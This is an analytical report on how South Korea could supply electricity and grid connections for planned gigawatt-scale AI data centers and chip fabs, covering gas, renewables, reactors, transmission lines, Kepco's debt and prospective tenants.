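The 26 reactors run at close to full power except during maintenance. Gas plants could increase their output far more. The country has about 46 GW of them, and in 2024 they generated about 41% of their maximum output. At 56%, they would generate another 59 TWh a year, as much as 8.4 GW of data centers would use at 80% utilization. The existing plants could therefore supply the whole first phase on most days, but not on the hottest summer evenings.

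In the 11th national electricity plan, adopted in 2025, the government aimed to get about 35% of electricity from nuclear power and 29% from renewables by 2038, with coal and gas at 10% to 11% each. The demand forecast of August 2026 was much higher, so planners now have to redo the shares of renewables, nuclear power and gas, according to 이 (2026), *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다*. The government has not yet published the new shares.

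### Renewables and storage

On 4 August the climate ministry presented President Lee with a plan to make the country an "electrostate" that powers AI with clean electricity. *Korea unveils plan to power AI boom entirely with clean energy* (Jung, 2026) lists solar farms on reclaimed land and near the North Korean border, more rooftop panels, faster offshore wind development, batteries and pumped-storage hydropower. The ministry wants to reach 100 GW of renewable capacity ahead of schedule. It did not give a cost or an amount for each source.

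South Korea had roughly 35 GW of renewables in 2025. To reach 100 GW by 2030, it would have to add 13 GW a year, three to four times its recent pace.

The Korea Energy Economics Institute expected 100 GW of renewables to generate about 150 TWh a year, assuming 80 GW of solar and 20 GW of wind, 류 reported. That is far below the 260 TWh the institute expects the data centers and chip clusters to use. Only about 100 TWh of the renewable output would be new, because existing panels and turbines already supply the rest to other customers. The institute's Park Woo-young called more renewables necessary but not sufficient.

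A data center drawing a constant gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. One gigawatt of the institute's mix produces only 1.5 TWh a year, about 17% of what it would produce at constant full power (its capacity factor), so matching the data center's annual consumption would take about six gigawatts of the mix.

| Source | Capacity factor | Capacity needed for one constant gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 15% | 6.7 GW |
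| Wind | 26% | 3.9 GW |
| 80% solar, 20% wind | 17% | 5.8 GW |

The solar factor is a typical Korean value, and the wind factor follows from that value and the institute's total. At 80% utilization, the first 8.4 GW of data centers would use the output of 39 GW of the mix, and all 18.4 GW would use the output of 86 GW.

These amounts balance only over a whole year. On a sunny day, 6.7 GW of panels produce more than one gigawatt for roughly nine hours. Batteries would have to supply one gigawatt for the other 15 hours, or 15 gigawatt-hours (GWh). They lose about 15% of the energy they store, which raises the solar capacity needed to 7.4 GW. In 2025 the government held two tenders for grid batteries, each for about 3.2 GWh. One gigawatt of data centers would need almost five tenders of that size.

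If solar farms cost 1.2 trillion won per gigawatt and batteries cost $150 per kilowatt-hour, enough panels and batteries to supply a constant gigawatt would cost about 12 trillion won. That is about a sixth of what SK Telecom expects a gigawatt of data centers to cost, so a company that needs power quickly could afford them.

Batteries can't cheaply cover a week of cloud, which would take about 170 GWh of storage for the same gigawatt. A data center on solar power therefore still needs the grid or a gas plant as backup. Pumped-storage plants, which pump water uphill when power is plentiful and release it through turbines later, can run for longer than most batteries. But they take many years to build, and the next ones are due from 2030.

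**Offshore wind** suits data centers better, because the wind also blows at night and in winter. The institute expects large-scale commercial operation only between 2030 and 2035. In December 2025 the government set a target of 25 GW by 2035. At a capacity factor of 30%, that would produce 66 TWh a year, which is enough for the whole first phase but would come years after the phase is due to open. South Korea had well under 1 GW of offshore wind in operation in 2025, so even 2035 is ambitious.

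### Reactors under construction and planned

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-owned reactor operator, aims to complete two 1.4 GW reactors near Ulsan, Saeul 3 in the first half of 2027 and Saeul 4 a year later, according to the weekly Hankyoreh 21. At a capacity factor of 85%, each would produce 10.4 TWh a year, almost exactly what the 1.5 GW of data centers with published completion dates would use.

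Another pair of reactors, Shin Hanul 3 and 4 on the east coast, is due in 2032 and 2033. In June 2026 the operator chose Yeongdeok, also on the east coast, for two more large reactors totaling 2.8 GW, and Gijang in Busan for a 0.7 GW small modular reactor plant (World Nuclear News, *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build*, 2026). It aims to finish the Gijang plant in 2035 and the Yeongdeok reactors in 2037 and 2038, Seoul Shinmun reported.

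Korean reactors are cheap to build by international standards. The budget for Shin Hanul 3 and 4 is about 11.7 trillion won, or 4.2 trillion per gigawatt. Allowing for maintenance downtime, a constant supply of one gigawatt would cost about 5 trillion won to build, less than half the price of the solar panels and batteries. The drawback of nuclear power for this plan is that reactors take a long time to build.

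Extending the life of old reactors would take effect sooner than building new ones. The original licenses of ten reactors, with a combined capacity of about 8.5 GW, expire between 2023 and 2029. The regulator approved the first of these extensions, for Kori 2 in Busan, in November 2025. The institute listed extensions among the steps to take by 2030. They add nothing to present supply, but without them the country would lose as much capacity as the first phase of data centers needs.

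### How fast South Korea could build more reactors

In early July the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, said that the Hanbit plant in South Jeolla and the Saeul plant each had room for two more reactors. The four reactors would add 5.6 GW. Estimates of how long they would take differ by almost ten years.

| Basis of the estimate | Time | Completion, counting from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
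| Kim Sung-whan, if sites are ready | About 7 years | About the end of 2033 |
| Kang Hoon-sik, Lee's chief of staff | 9 to 10 years | 2036 or early 2037 |
| The government's 11th plan | 13 years 11 months | December 2040 |
| Average of the six latest reactors | Over 16 years 9 months | Late 2043 |

The estimates probably start from different points. Hankyoreh 21 measured the time from the six reactors' entry in a national plan to their completion, which includes siting and permits. Kim assumed that a site was available. Kang said a plant usually takes 9 to 10 years and that the government would look for ways to shorten this.

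Hanbit and Saeul already have reactors, so Kim can reasonably leave out the search for a site. But construction alone has recently taken more than seven years. Saeul 3 will have taken about ten years from the first pouring of concrete in 2017.

The six latest reactors, all of the same design, were on average more than seven years late. Workers had to replace cables at Saeul 1 and 2 because suppliers had forged the test certificates. After an earthquake near Gyeongju in 2016, the regulator tightened its seismic standards. New environmental rules and a 52-hour limit on the working week caused further delays. Some of these problems were unusual, but large projects often have unusual problems, and a seven-year schedule leaves no time for the delays they cause.

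### The dispute over reactors for the Honam fabs

The government expects the four Honam fabs to need 6.3 GW, but the climate ministry estimates that the region has only 3 to 5 GW to spare. In *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic*, Nam (2026) calculated that filling the gap would take about two new reactors. He doubted that they could run before the memory boom faded or Lee's term ended in June 2030. The first fab is due to start production that same month, so by every published estimate it would open before the new reactors were running.

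Kim answered part of this objection in a radio interview on 3 July, saying that Honam's renewables, the Hanbit reactors and new gas plants on the sites of closed coal plants in South Chungcheong could supply the cluster as currently planned. He added that supplying a larger cluster would be difficult, and that the government should quickly examine whether it needed more reactors.

This makes the new reactors a plan for later fabs, which is more realistic. South Jeolla already generates more than twice as much electricity as it uses, and the four fabs will not all need full power in 2030. But much of the surplus is solar power, and fabs run all night, so Kim's answer depends heavily on gas. SK's planned 1 GW data center in Honam would draw on the same surplus.

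A more urgent problem is that the existing Hanbit reactors, which have a combined capacity of about 6 GW, are running out of room in the water pools that hold their spent fuel. A reactor with no room for its spent fuel eventually has to stop. In March 2026 the pools were more than 85% full, and those of units 3 and 4 were more than 90% full. Nam reported that the pools will fill up by 2030 at the current rate.

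The operator began designing an additional storage facility in 2023, but local opposition delayed it, and public consultation started only in late June 2026. New reactors at Hanbit would need still more storage. South Korea has no final repository for spent fuel, so residents have reason to fear that a temporary facility would become permanent. In July an anti-nuclear coalition from Gwangju and South Jeolla protested against the proposed reactors. If storage falls behind schedule, the region could lose part of its largest steady source of power just as the first fab opens.

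### Small modular reactors

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 megawatts (MW), and manufacturers hope to make most of it in a factory. The planned 0.7 GW at Gijang would come from several modules of the Korean i-SMR design, each producing about 170 MW. Its developers aim for design approval in 2028, which would leave about seven years to build the first plant of its kind by 2035.

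The i-SMR uses conventional fuel, in which less than 5% of the uranium is fissile. Many other SMR designs need fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%. Few companies outside Russia produce that fuel commercially, so a buyer of one of those designs could have a finished reactor and no fuel.

At full power, the whole Gijang plant could run a data center site about half the size of GS's first stage at Donghae. Small modular reactors could matter more after 2035 if factory production makes them quick and cheap to build, but no one has yet shown this on a commercial scale.

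### The public consultation on nuclear power

A panel of 300 citizens is to discuss nuclear power's future share of electricity from 11 to 13 December 2026. Segye Ilbo reports that organizers plan to ask the panel for an upper and a lower limit on that share, rather than whether to build new reactors. The government would then complete the 12th electricity plan by February 2027.

The process has lost support on both sides. Environmental groups initially refused to nominate experts because they thought the government wanted to justify expansion. On 23 November the three experts who favor expansion suspended their participation because they wanted the panel to consider the mix in 2050 as well as 2040. Two days later, neutral experts gave a briefing instead of the planned debate. It started at 8:30 a.m., and many of the 100 seats were empty, Hankyoreh reported. Panel members began receiving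 a 208-page briefing book only about two weeks before their meeting.

The dates are disputed because the government wants advice on supplying demand up to 2040, but construction takes so long that reactors approved now would probably start running after that. Jeong Beom-jin, a nuclear engineering professor at Kyung Hee University and one of the three who withdrew, told Hankyoreh 21 that the 11th plan had already settled supply up to 2038, so the panel could influence only two years. He also conceded that no demand forecast existed to support exact shares for 2050.

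If South Korea kept every present reactor open and finished all those under construction or with chosen sites, it would have about 35 GW of nuclear capacity in 2040. At a capacity factor of 85%, those reactors would produce about 260 TWh a year, or 31% of the 847 TWh in the August forecast. The panel could ask for a higher share, but the country could reach it only if demand were lower than forecast or it built reactors much faster than before.

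### Gas and coal

Two weeks after the ministry presented its clean energy plan, Kim said gas generation would "inevitably" rise somewhat. Existing gas plants could provide most of that increase. New plants can also run day and night, close to the customer.

A subsidiary of the Chinese state company CGN opened a gas-fired plant in Seosan, on the west coast, on 24 July 2026. Li (2026) reported that it has a capacity of 557 MW and can generate up to 3.9 TWh a year. Supplying 8.4 GW of data centers at 80% utilization would take 15 such plants. The Seosan turbines can burn a mixture of 30% hydrogen and 70% natural gas. If the 30% is by volume, as is usual, this would cut carbon dioxide emissions by only about a tenth, because hydrogen contains much less energy per liter than natural gas.

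A large gas plant takes about three years to build, after permits and the wait for turbines. Turbine manufacturers around the world have several years of orders to fill, partly because of data centers. Doosan Enerbility makes large turbines in South Korea, which may shorten the wait, but a plant ordered in early 2027 would probably still miss the 2029 target. The gas plants that Kim expects in South Chungcheong would replace coal plants, so they would add little to total capacity.

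**Fuel** is the main expense of a gas plant. At an assumed price of $12 per million British thermal units and 55% efficiency, the gas needed to generate one gigawatt continuously would cost nearly 1 trillion won a year. South Korea imports almost all its gas as liquefied natural gas (LNG). Running the whole first phase on LNG would require about 7 million more tons a year, increasing the country's imports by around 15%. Each new gas-powered data center would therefore make electricity costs more dependent on foreign suppliers and shipping routes. Reactors also use imported fuel, but operators can easily store enough uranium to last for years.

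**On-site generators** are faster to install than large power stations. Small gas turbines, like those at the Abilene and Memphis sites, can arrive in months if a manufacturer has them in stock. They usually turn only 35% to 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, so they burn about 50% more gas than a large modern plant for the same output. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, are nearly as efficient as a large plant. They cost more per gigawatt, but installers can add them in small blocks.

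South Korea already has more than 1 GW of fuel cells, and SK Ecoplant sells them. SK also owns a 1.2 GW gas plant in Ulsan, near its first site. Fuel cells and the gas plant would be the quickest ways for SK to add capacity if its grid connection were late, but the group has not announced plans to power its full 5 GW this way. On-site generators need gas pipelines, air pollution permits and backup for maintenance.

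**Coal** is available immediately, since the country's coal plants also ran at only about half of their capacity in 2024. The government has promised to stop using coal for power by 2040, but a special bill to support coal workers and the towns losing their plants would let the state keep some plants as a "security" reserve. The environmental group Solutions for Our Climate warned that new gas plants and coal plants kept in reserve would reverse the energy transition while grid and market problems held back renewables.

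Coal plants that ran only in emergencies would emit little, but rising demand could turn this reserve into regular supply. There is a similar conflict on a smaller scale in Donghae, where GS plans to complete its data center in 2030. Under the 2040 promise, the coal plant there could supply it for only ten years.

Jeong Taek-jung chairs the Korea RE100 Council, which represents companies that want to use only renewable electricity. He argued against relying on new power stations alone and called for storage, market reforms and payments to customers who use less electricity at peak times, so that existing plants could meet more demand. His argument is strong for the first phase, because the shortage occurs at particular hours and places rather than throughout the year.

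### The effect on emissions

If gas-fired power stations supplied the first 8.4 GW at 80% utilization, they would emit about 22 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 3% of South Korea's current greenhouse gas emissions. Coal-fired stations would emit about 50 million tons. For all 18.4 GW, gas-fired stations would emit about 48 million tons.

The larger amount would be very hard to reconcile with the country's climate targets. In November 2025 the government promised to cut total emissions by 53% to 61% from 2018 levels by 2035, and power-sector emissions by about 69% to 75%. All power generation could then emit roughly 70 to 90 million tons a year, and gas-powered data centers would account for more than half of that.

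Buying renewable electricity for the data centers would not necessarily prevent this. If a company buys the output of a solar farm that already exists, other customers have to use more electricity from gas or coal. Emissions fall only if the company pays for additional clean supply, and even then gas plants may supply the data centers at night.

### Which sources could arrive by 2029 and by 2035

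The lower estimates for solar and wind assume that the country adds 4 GW of solar a year from 2026. The higher ones assume it reaches 100 GW in 2030 and then builds no more.

| Source | Extra electricity a year by the end of 2029 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing gas plants, used at 56% instead of 41% | 59 TWh | 59 TWh |
| Solar and wind | 21 to 78 TWh | 53 to 98 TWh |
| Saeul 3 and 4 | 21 TWh | 21 TWh |
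| Shin Hanul 3 and 4 | None | 21 TWh |
| Gijang SMR plant | None | 5 TWh if on time |
| Yeongdeok reactors | None | None |
| Four more reactors at Hanbit and Saeul | None | None, unless Kim's seven years hold |

The data centers with published schedules would need only 10.5 TWh in 2029, so a shortage of generation is unlikely to delay them. If all 8.4 GW of data centers opened on time, they would need 59 TWh. Assuming solar grows slowly, the two Saeul reactors and new solar plants would produce 42 TWh, and gas could easily supply the other 17 TWh. Gas would actually supply considerably more than that, because chip factories, heat pumps and electric cars will also need more electricity by then and the government wants to close coal plants.

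By 2035, all 18.4 GW of data centers would need 129 TWh a year. New renewables and reactors would produce about 100 TWh at the slow pace and about 145 TWh at the fast pace, but even at the fast pace the data centers would have to share that electricity with the new fabs. How clean the second phase is will therefore depend mostly on how quickly the country builds solar and wind power.

The institute would wait until 2030 to 2035 to decide on further reactors and SMRs, although Park warned that slow projects need early decisions. At the official construction time, a reactor approved in 2030 would start operating in the mid-2040s, when it could replace gas at data centers that had already been running for ten years.

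## Transmission lines and Kepco's debt

South Korea's grid cannot carry all the electricity its power stations could generate to the places that need it. Most large stations are on the coasts, while the capital region uses about 40% of the country's electricity. Seoul generates only about a tenth of what it uses. New long-distance lines take around a decade, so the government wants data centers near the power stations instead. Those sites still need substations and local lines, and Kepco, which has to connect them, owes 210.7 trillion won.

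### Why the sites are in the provinces

The mismatch is largest on the east coast. Its nuclear and coal plants can produce about 18 GW, but the lines from them can carry only about 11 GW, so Donghae has power to spare. Honam has a similar problem with solar power on sunny days.

Building more lines would take too long for the first phase. A 345-kilovolt line, a standard voltage for long-distance transmission, should take about nine years from planning to completion, but recent ones have taken about 13. One in South Chungcheong took 21 years and opened in 2025. 류 reported that 30 of the 54 grid projects in the 11th national electricity plan are likely to be late. A data center that needed a new long-distance line would miss the 2029 target, and probably the 2035 one, if planning for the line began in 2027.

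At the public forum where he presented his demand estimates, Park Woo-young said the government used to choose an industrial site and then extend the grid to it, but now has to find spare power first. The first-phase data centers largely follow this rule, but the chip plants at Yongin, near Seoul, do not.

### How a data center gets connected

A developer that wants 10 MW or more of power first asks Kepco whether the local grid has enough capacity. If it does, the developer submits a grid impact assessment, which examines how the new load would affect the surrounding network. After passing, the developer has a year to apply for a connection, and then signs a supply contract. Kepco normally connects sites above 400 MW at 345 kilovolts, so a gigawatt site needs a very large substation.

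| Step | Typical time | What the government has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid impact assessment | About three months at Donghae | Priority for AI data centers, some waivers outside the capital region |
| Connection application | Within a year of passing | No deadline in the draft rules for sites with a waiver |
| Substation and local line | Several years where the grid is full | Private companies may build transmission lines |
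| New long-distance line, if needed | 9 years planned, about 13 in practice | Private companies may build transmission lines |

The law firm Mallesons' guide for investors, *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*, attributes the long wait for power to a shortage of transformers and lines in areas of high demand. Developers of large sites also have to file an energy use plan.

Developers have applied for far more power than the government's target. Between August 2024 and June 2026, they requested 67.4 GW, including 62.8 GW for data centers, according to *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026). Kepco's first check found that it could supply 39.9 GW, but only 7 GW had completed the full assessment. The remaining 33 GW is about four times the first phase. Much of it may never be built, but until developers drop out, Kepco cannot easily tell which substations have spare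 capacity.

The scoring strongly favors the provinces. Under rules in force since 16 November 2026, a project can earn up to 55 points for technical factors, such as spare grid capacity, and up to 45 for non-technical ones, such as the share of its own electricity that the region generates. The pass mark is 70, but data centers in the capital region now need 75. Assessors can also add or subtract up to 15 points for the project's effect on the spread of demand, and subtract 5 for heavy power use in a small area.

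A site near Seoul with no points for regional self-sufficiency and both full deductions would score at most 70 before any bonus points, too low to pass. Data center companies object that the higher pass mark singles out their industry. They have a point, since a chip plant using a gigawatt strains the same lines. But most developers had already moved away from Seoul. In the trial period before the new rules, 64 of the 92 data center projects, with 7 of the 8.9 GW, were outside the capital region.

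A special act on AI data centers, promulgated on 9 June 2026, **waives** the grid assessment for sites outside the capital region, up to a size limit that officials were still setting in September. They were discussing 100 MW, according to 최. Later expansions would count toward the limit, so a developer could not split a gigawatt site into small exempt pieces. The large sites in the 8.4 GW plan would therefore still need an assessment.

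The government announced a fast track for those sites in November. Officials will review large AI data centers first, and projects in special AI data center zones will skip the non-technical part of the assessment, according to 이데일리's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026). The fast track reduces paperwork but adds no grid capacity. The assessment at Donghae was already quick, so the larger delays are likely to come later, when builders need transformers and lines.

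The waiver could even make those delays worse. The draft decree set no deadline for exempt projects to start, and a person involved in the drafting told 최 that the act did not provide for one. So a developer could reserve scarce capacity at a good site and leave it unused. A deadline like the one-year rule for ordinary assessments would be an obvious remedy.

AI data centers also pose a technical problem for the grid because thousands of processors can start or pause together, changing a site's power use by megawatts within a thousandth of a second. The climate ministry plans to issue special connection rules by the end of 2026, according to *AI 데이터센터 전력 0.001초마다 '출렁'…정부, 전용 그리드코드 만든다* (이, 2026). GS broke ground at Donghae before those rules were due, so it may have to add batteries or other equipment to its design.

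### Buying power directly from a generator

Most customers can buy electricity only from Kepco, with three main exceptions. Since 2021, companies have been able to sign power purchase agreements with renewable generators. The second is the 2024 rule for areas short of transmission lines, and GS could use it at Donghae. The third is for special "distributed energy" zones, where local generators can supply local customers. Ulsan, where SK is building its first site, became one of these zones at the end of 2025.

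A direct contract sets the seller and price of the electricity but does not provide a connection, and the customer usually pays Kepco to use its lines. Such a contract would help GS at Donghae only if the local grid could carry the power from the plant to the data center.

These contracts could hurt Kepco. It has raised industrial prices more than household prices in recent years, so a large customer has good reason to leave if a generator offers a lower price. Kepco would keep the customers whose bills cover less of its costs. The government therefore has to choose between cheaper power for data centers and more income for Kepco, which must build their lines.

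### The main planned lines

| Project | Capacity | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| West coast link, first stage | 2 GW | Included in the total for all stages | 2030 |
| West coast link, all stages | 8 GW | About 12 trillion won | 2038, later stages under review |
| East coast to the capital region | 8 GW in two stages | 561 billion won for one order of 40 transformers | First planned for 2019, still under construction |
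| New wires on existing lines | Up to about double on each line | Not set | 2030 |

The west coast link is to carry electricity from Honam to the capital region through undersea cables. It will use high-voltage direct current (HVDC), which loses less power over long distances than the alternating current in ordinary lines. A converter station is needed at each end to change between the two. The first stage will run from Saemangeum to Seohwaseong, south of Seoul.

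Its 2030 date depends on equipment that Korean companies have not yet built at this scale. Kepco chose Hyosung Heavy Industries to develop the converter valves and controls. Hyosung has put a 200 MW system into service and is now developing a 2 GW one. Four companies are developing the transformers, and test results are due around 2027, according to *우태희의 효성, HVDC 핵심설비 선점…LS는 ‘원팀’ 맞불* (홍, 2026). If the tests went badly, Kepco would have about three years to fix the design or buy abroad.

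The Honam fabs have also weakened the case for the link's later stages. Kepco planned the link to take surplus power north, but the four fabs alone would need more than the region has to spare. The government is going ahead with the first stage and may revise the rest after it completes the 12th electricity plan. That is sensible, because Honam will still have extra solar power at midday and may at times need to bring power in, though batteries could store some of the solar power for the fabs to use at night.

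이 (2026), in *서해안 에너지고속도로 직접 생산유발 14.6조…"민간 BT 방식 도입해야*, reported an estimate from supporters of the link that building and running it would generate 14.6 trillion won of economic output, and that supplying all its power to chipmakers would generate another 159 trillion won. The second figure is a poor guide to the link's value, because the fabs also need land, machines, workers and customers.

On the east coast, Kepco is building an HVDC line toward Seoul. In 2024 the city of Hanam refused to let it expand the substation where the line will end, and Kepco had to win an appeal to proceed. The cable maker Taihan won a contract for the line as late as June 2026, according to 메트로신문's *대한전선, 국가 전력망 사업 수주…"HVDC 경쟁력 입증* (2026). Once the line opens, power stations near Donghae will be able to sell more electricity to Seoul. That would relieve the capital region but reduce the surplus that drew GS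 to the coast.

Replacing the wires on existing pylons is quicker than building new lines. Wires with a carbon-composite core instead of a steel one can carry about twice as much power, according to the manufacturer LS Cable. In October the government promised to install such wires by 2030. 홍 (2026) reported in *송전탑 더 짓기 어렵자 전선 바꾼다…LS·대한전선 '수주 기회'* that the government had not yet chosen the lines or set a budget. The substations and other equipment at each end must also be able to handle the extra power.

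### Miryang and the current disputes

Local resistance is a major reason for the delays. In 2001 Kepco chose a route through Miryang, in the southeast, for a line from the Shin Kori nuclear plant. From 2005 residents demanded that it cancel the project because they feared for their health and land values and did not want pylons beside their fields. Two residents died by suicide during the protests. More than 20 people were injured in 2014 when the authorities broke up a sit-in, Nam reported. Kepco finished the line that year, 13 years after choosing the route.

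The dispute in Miryang led to a 2014 law that requires compensation for lost property value near the largest lines and lets some residents sell their homes to Kepco. A second law, in force since September 2025, speeds up permits for major lines and increases payments to landowners and local governments. These payments address complaints about property better than complaints about fairness, since residents along a line live with the pylons while customers far away use the power. Many residents also do not want to trade their landscape for money.

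The dispute has moved to the lines for Yongin, which would bring power from other regions to the chip plants there. The energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, met leaders of groups opposing the pylons in May and presented a plan to residents' representatives on 5 August. The plan would cut the number of new pylons by up to 40% and bury more lines near homes, according to *기후부, 전력망 갈등 해법 내놨다…송전철탑 최대 40% 감축·지중화 확대* (이, 2026). It would also give residents a more open process for choosing routes and a share of the benefits.

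Much of the reduction depends on placing fabs and data centers close to power stations and storing Honam's solar power locally. The megaprojects in the provinces could therefore keep pylons out of some villages. But the government is also speeding up construction at Yongin, which raises demand where lines are hardest to build. Burying lines reduces opposition but costs several times as much as hanging them from pylons, and Kepco has little money to spare.

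### Where Kepco's debt came from

Kepco buys electricity from generators and sells it at prices the government approves. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, fuel prices soared, and the government held back electricity price increases to protect households and businesses. Kepco's sales covered only about 65% of its supply costs that year (Jo, 2026, *Why Kepco wants five years of chipmakers’ power bills upfront*). Kepco borrowed the difference, so the debt is in effect a subsidy to electricity users that it has not yet recovered.

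Kepco is profitable again if its subsidiaries are included, but its debt is still growing, by about 5 trillion won in the first half of 2026. Interest came to 2.1 trillion won in those six months, or 43% of the group's operating profit of 4.9 trillion won.

Kepco's published plan includes 72.8 trillion won of grid investment by 2038. Jo reported that, with the new projects, the need is now roughly 100 trillion won. Spread evenly over the 12 years from 2027, that would be about 8.3 trillion a year. If Kepco kept earning at its early 2026 rate, it would have about 5.6 trillion a year left after interest, before tax and other investments. It would have more cash than that because depreciation reduces profit but not cash, although it also has to replace old equipment.

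A temporary rule lets Kepco issue bonds worth up to five times its capital and reserves. When the rule expires at the end of 2027, the limit will return to twice its capital and reserves. Unless lawmakers extend the rule or Kepco's capital grows, its bond limit will fall by 60% just as work on the new lines should be speeding up.

The government has two other ways to raise money. It could let Kepco charge more, but as of the third quarter of 2026 regular electricity prices had not changed for 13 quarters, and a general election is due in 2028. It could also bring in private builders. On 20 August the National Assembly ended Kepco's monopoly on building transmission lines. Under one proposed arrangement, a private company would pay for construction and then transfer the line to Kepco. This could speed up the work, but Kepco would still have to pay for the line later, plus a return for the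 builder.

### The request for five years of bills in advance

In September 2026 Kepco asked Samsung Electronics to prepay 20 trillion won for electricity and SK Hynix to prepay 5 trillion, about five times their electricity bills for 2025. Kepco wanted the money to fund the grid around the chip clusters and limit its borrowing, according to *한전, 삼전닉스에 전기료 25조 선납 제안* (이, 2026).

The companies would have paid in installments over about a year. Kepco would then have deducted their monthly bills for 2027 to 2031 from the balance and paid interest on what remained. According to 张 in *韩国电力向三星、SK海力士要求预付25万亿韩元电费*, the interest rate under discussion was higher than the rate on two-year government bonds and equal to or slightly lower than the rate on Kepco's own bonds. Customers can already pay early, but in 2025 they prepaid only about 390 billion won, most of it from public bodies.

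The arrangement was essentially a loan. Kepco would have received 25 trillion won early and then about 5 trillion less in cash each year until 2031. It would have owed electricity to the companies instead of money to bondholders, so its total liabilities would not have fallen much.

Kepco would have saved very little interest. If the balance fell steadily from 25 trillion won to zero, it would average 12.5 trillion. An interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower than on Kepco's bonds would then save 12.5 billion won a year, about what Kepco pays in interest every day. The main attraction was that the money would not count as bonds. But Kepco would also have lost the 5 trillion won a year in cash from 2028, when its bond limit was due to shrink.

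The chipmakers would have earned slightly more than on government bonds and might have reduced the risk of grid delays at their new fabs, but they would have tied up their money for years. They would have run little risk of paying for electricity they did not need, because fabs run around the clock even in bad years. But Kepco planned to put the money into the national grid first, and the reported terms included neither a guaranteed date for the companies' lines nor a fixed electricity price. The companies would therefore have borne the cost of late lines or higher prices despite paying early.

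Both companies refused. They were reluctant to commit so much money when the chip boom might not last five years, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's 2 major chipmakers reject KEPCO's proposal to prepay 5 yrs* (2026). 강 (2026) reported in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 한전 '25조 전기료 선납' 제안 거절* that documents Kepco gave to a lawmaker confirmed the refusal. 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 한전 '전기료 25조 선납' 제안 거절* that the companies took into account that the money could help build lines for their own clusters, but preferred to limit their financial uncertainty.

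The companies can hardly have refused mainly because they couldn't afford it. At third-quarter profit rates, Samsung would earn 20 trillion won in about 17 days, and SK Hynix would earn 5 trillion in less than a week. The offer was probably not good enough, because they can hold safe bonds that they are free to sell, and they expect the state to provide the grid anyway. Their refusal also shows how cautious they are about the next five years, even though they have announced investments that run much longer.

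### Regional prices and lines for one customer

A factory in Seoul and one beside a power station currently pay the same price for the same type of supply, although it costs more to bring power to Seoul. The climate ministry's work plan of 4 August includes prices that vary by region. Customers near power stations would pay less, and those in regions that import electricity would pay more. This would be fairer to areas that host power stations and pylons, but it could be unpopular in the capital region, where about half of all voters live.

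Lower regional electricity prices alone would probably not change where many AI data centers are built. A one-gigawatt site at 80% utilization uses about 7 TWh a year, which costs 1.26 trillion won at a typical industrial price of roughly 180 won per kilowatt-hour. A 10% discount would save 126 billion won a year, less than 0.2% of the 70 trillion won SK Telecom expects a gigawatt to cost. Getting connected a year earlier is worth much more to a developer, because expensive processors lose value while they sit without power. Regional prices would matter more to industries such as steel, where electricity is a larger share of costs.

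Customers generally pay for the equipment that connects their own site, while all electricity users pay for the shared grid through their bills. The state sometimes helps with the customer's share. In 2025 it offered to cover 70% of what chip companies would pay to bury lines for Yongin and Pyeongtaek. These two kinds of cost are hard to separate for a gigawatt data center, since Kepco may have to strengthen the shared grid for a single customer. If that customer later closed or used only half the expected power, other users would have to cover the cost.

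One way to protect them is to charge large customers for the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. In 2025 regulators in Ohio approved rules that require new large data centers to pay for at least 85% of their reserved power for up to 12 years. In October Eo Ki-gu, a lawmaker from South Korea's governing party, proposed easing the burden instead. He asked for changes to the basic charge, the part of the bill tied to a customer's capacity, to reflect that AI data centers open in stages. That would help builders such as GS, but it would also make it cheaper to hold unused grid capacity, unless the discount came with firm dates for each stage.

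## Who would use the computing capacity

By the end of November 2026, customers had firmly committed to only about 120 MW of the planned 8.4 GW, or 1.4%. Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts for 100 MW, at the Ulsan site it is building with SK Telecom. An American company has contracted for the other 20 MW, at Naver's site in Sejong. Voltgrid News noted that GS broke ground at Donghae without a publicly named tenant. More customers may have signed privately, since confidentiality agreements cover some of SK Telecom's talks.

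### How many processors a gigawatt holds

One gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 current Nvidia processors. Nvidia puts Naver's planned 200 MW at about 100,000 processors, or 2 kilowatts each, including a share of the site's other equipment. IEEE ComSoc's figures for SK's Ulsan site and the figures for the San Francisco agreements as a whole vary around that estimate.

| Basis | Power per processor | Processors in 1 GW | Processors in 8.4 GW |
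|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan: 100 MW, 60,000 processors | 1.7 kW | 600,000 | 5.0 million |
| Sejong: 200 MW, 100,000 processors | 2.0 kW | 500,000 | 4.2 million |
| Summit agreements: 5 GW, 2 million processors | 2.5 kW | 400,000 | 3.4 million |

Newer processors do more work but draw more power each, which probably explains much of the spread in processors per gigawatt. SK and AWS planned the Ulsan data center in 2025. Naver will mix Nvidia's Blackwell processors with the newer Vera Rubin generation, so a site filled only with Vera Rubin processors would probably hold closer to 400,000 per gigawatt.

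If each processor uses 2 kilowatts, the first phase would hold one for every 12 people in South Korea. The builders are therefore counting heavily on foreign customers.

### Foreign cloud and AI companies

Some of the agreements announced around the San Francisco summit are much firmer than others, and several are with suppliers or investors rather than users.

| Agreement | Capacity | State at the end of November 2026 |
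|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and AWS, Ulsan | 100 MW | Firm, under construction |
| SK Telecom and AWS, other sites | Gigawatt scale in the long term | Discussed in July |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | Gigawatt scale | Memorandum |
| SK and OpenAI | No firm figure | Memorandum from 2025, more talks in July 2026 |
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | Letter of intent |
| Naver and Brookfield | 200 MW | Nonbinding in July, signed in October |
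| Naver and Nvidia | Share purchase tied to the same 200 MW | Completed in November |
| Naver and an American AI company | About 20 MW | Contract |
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | None | Partnership to sell and deploy Claude |

**AWS** is the only large foreign cloud company with a site under construction in the plan. In July it talked with SK about expanding to other Korean regions, according to asiae.co.kr's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership*, but they announced no new contract.

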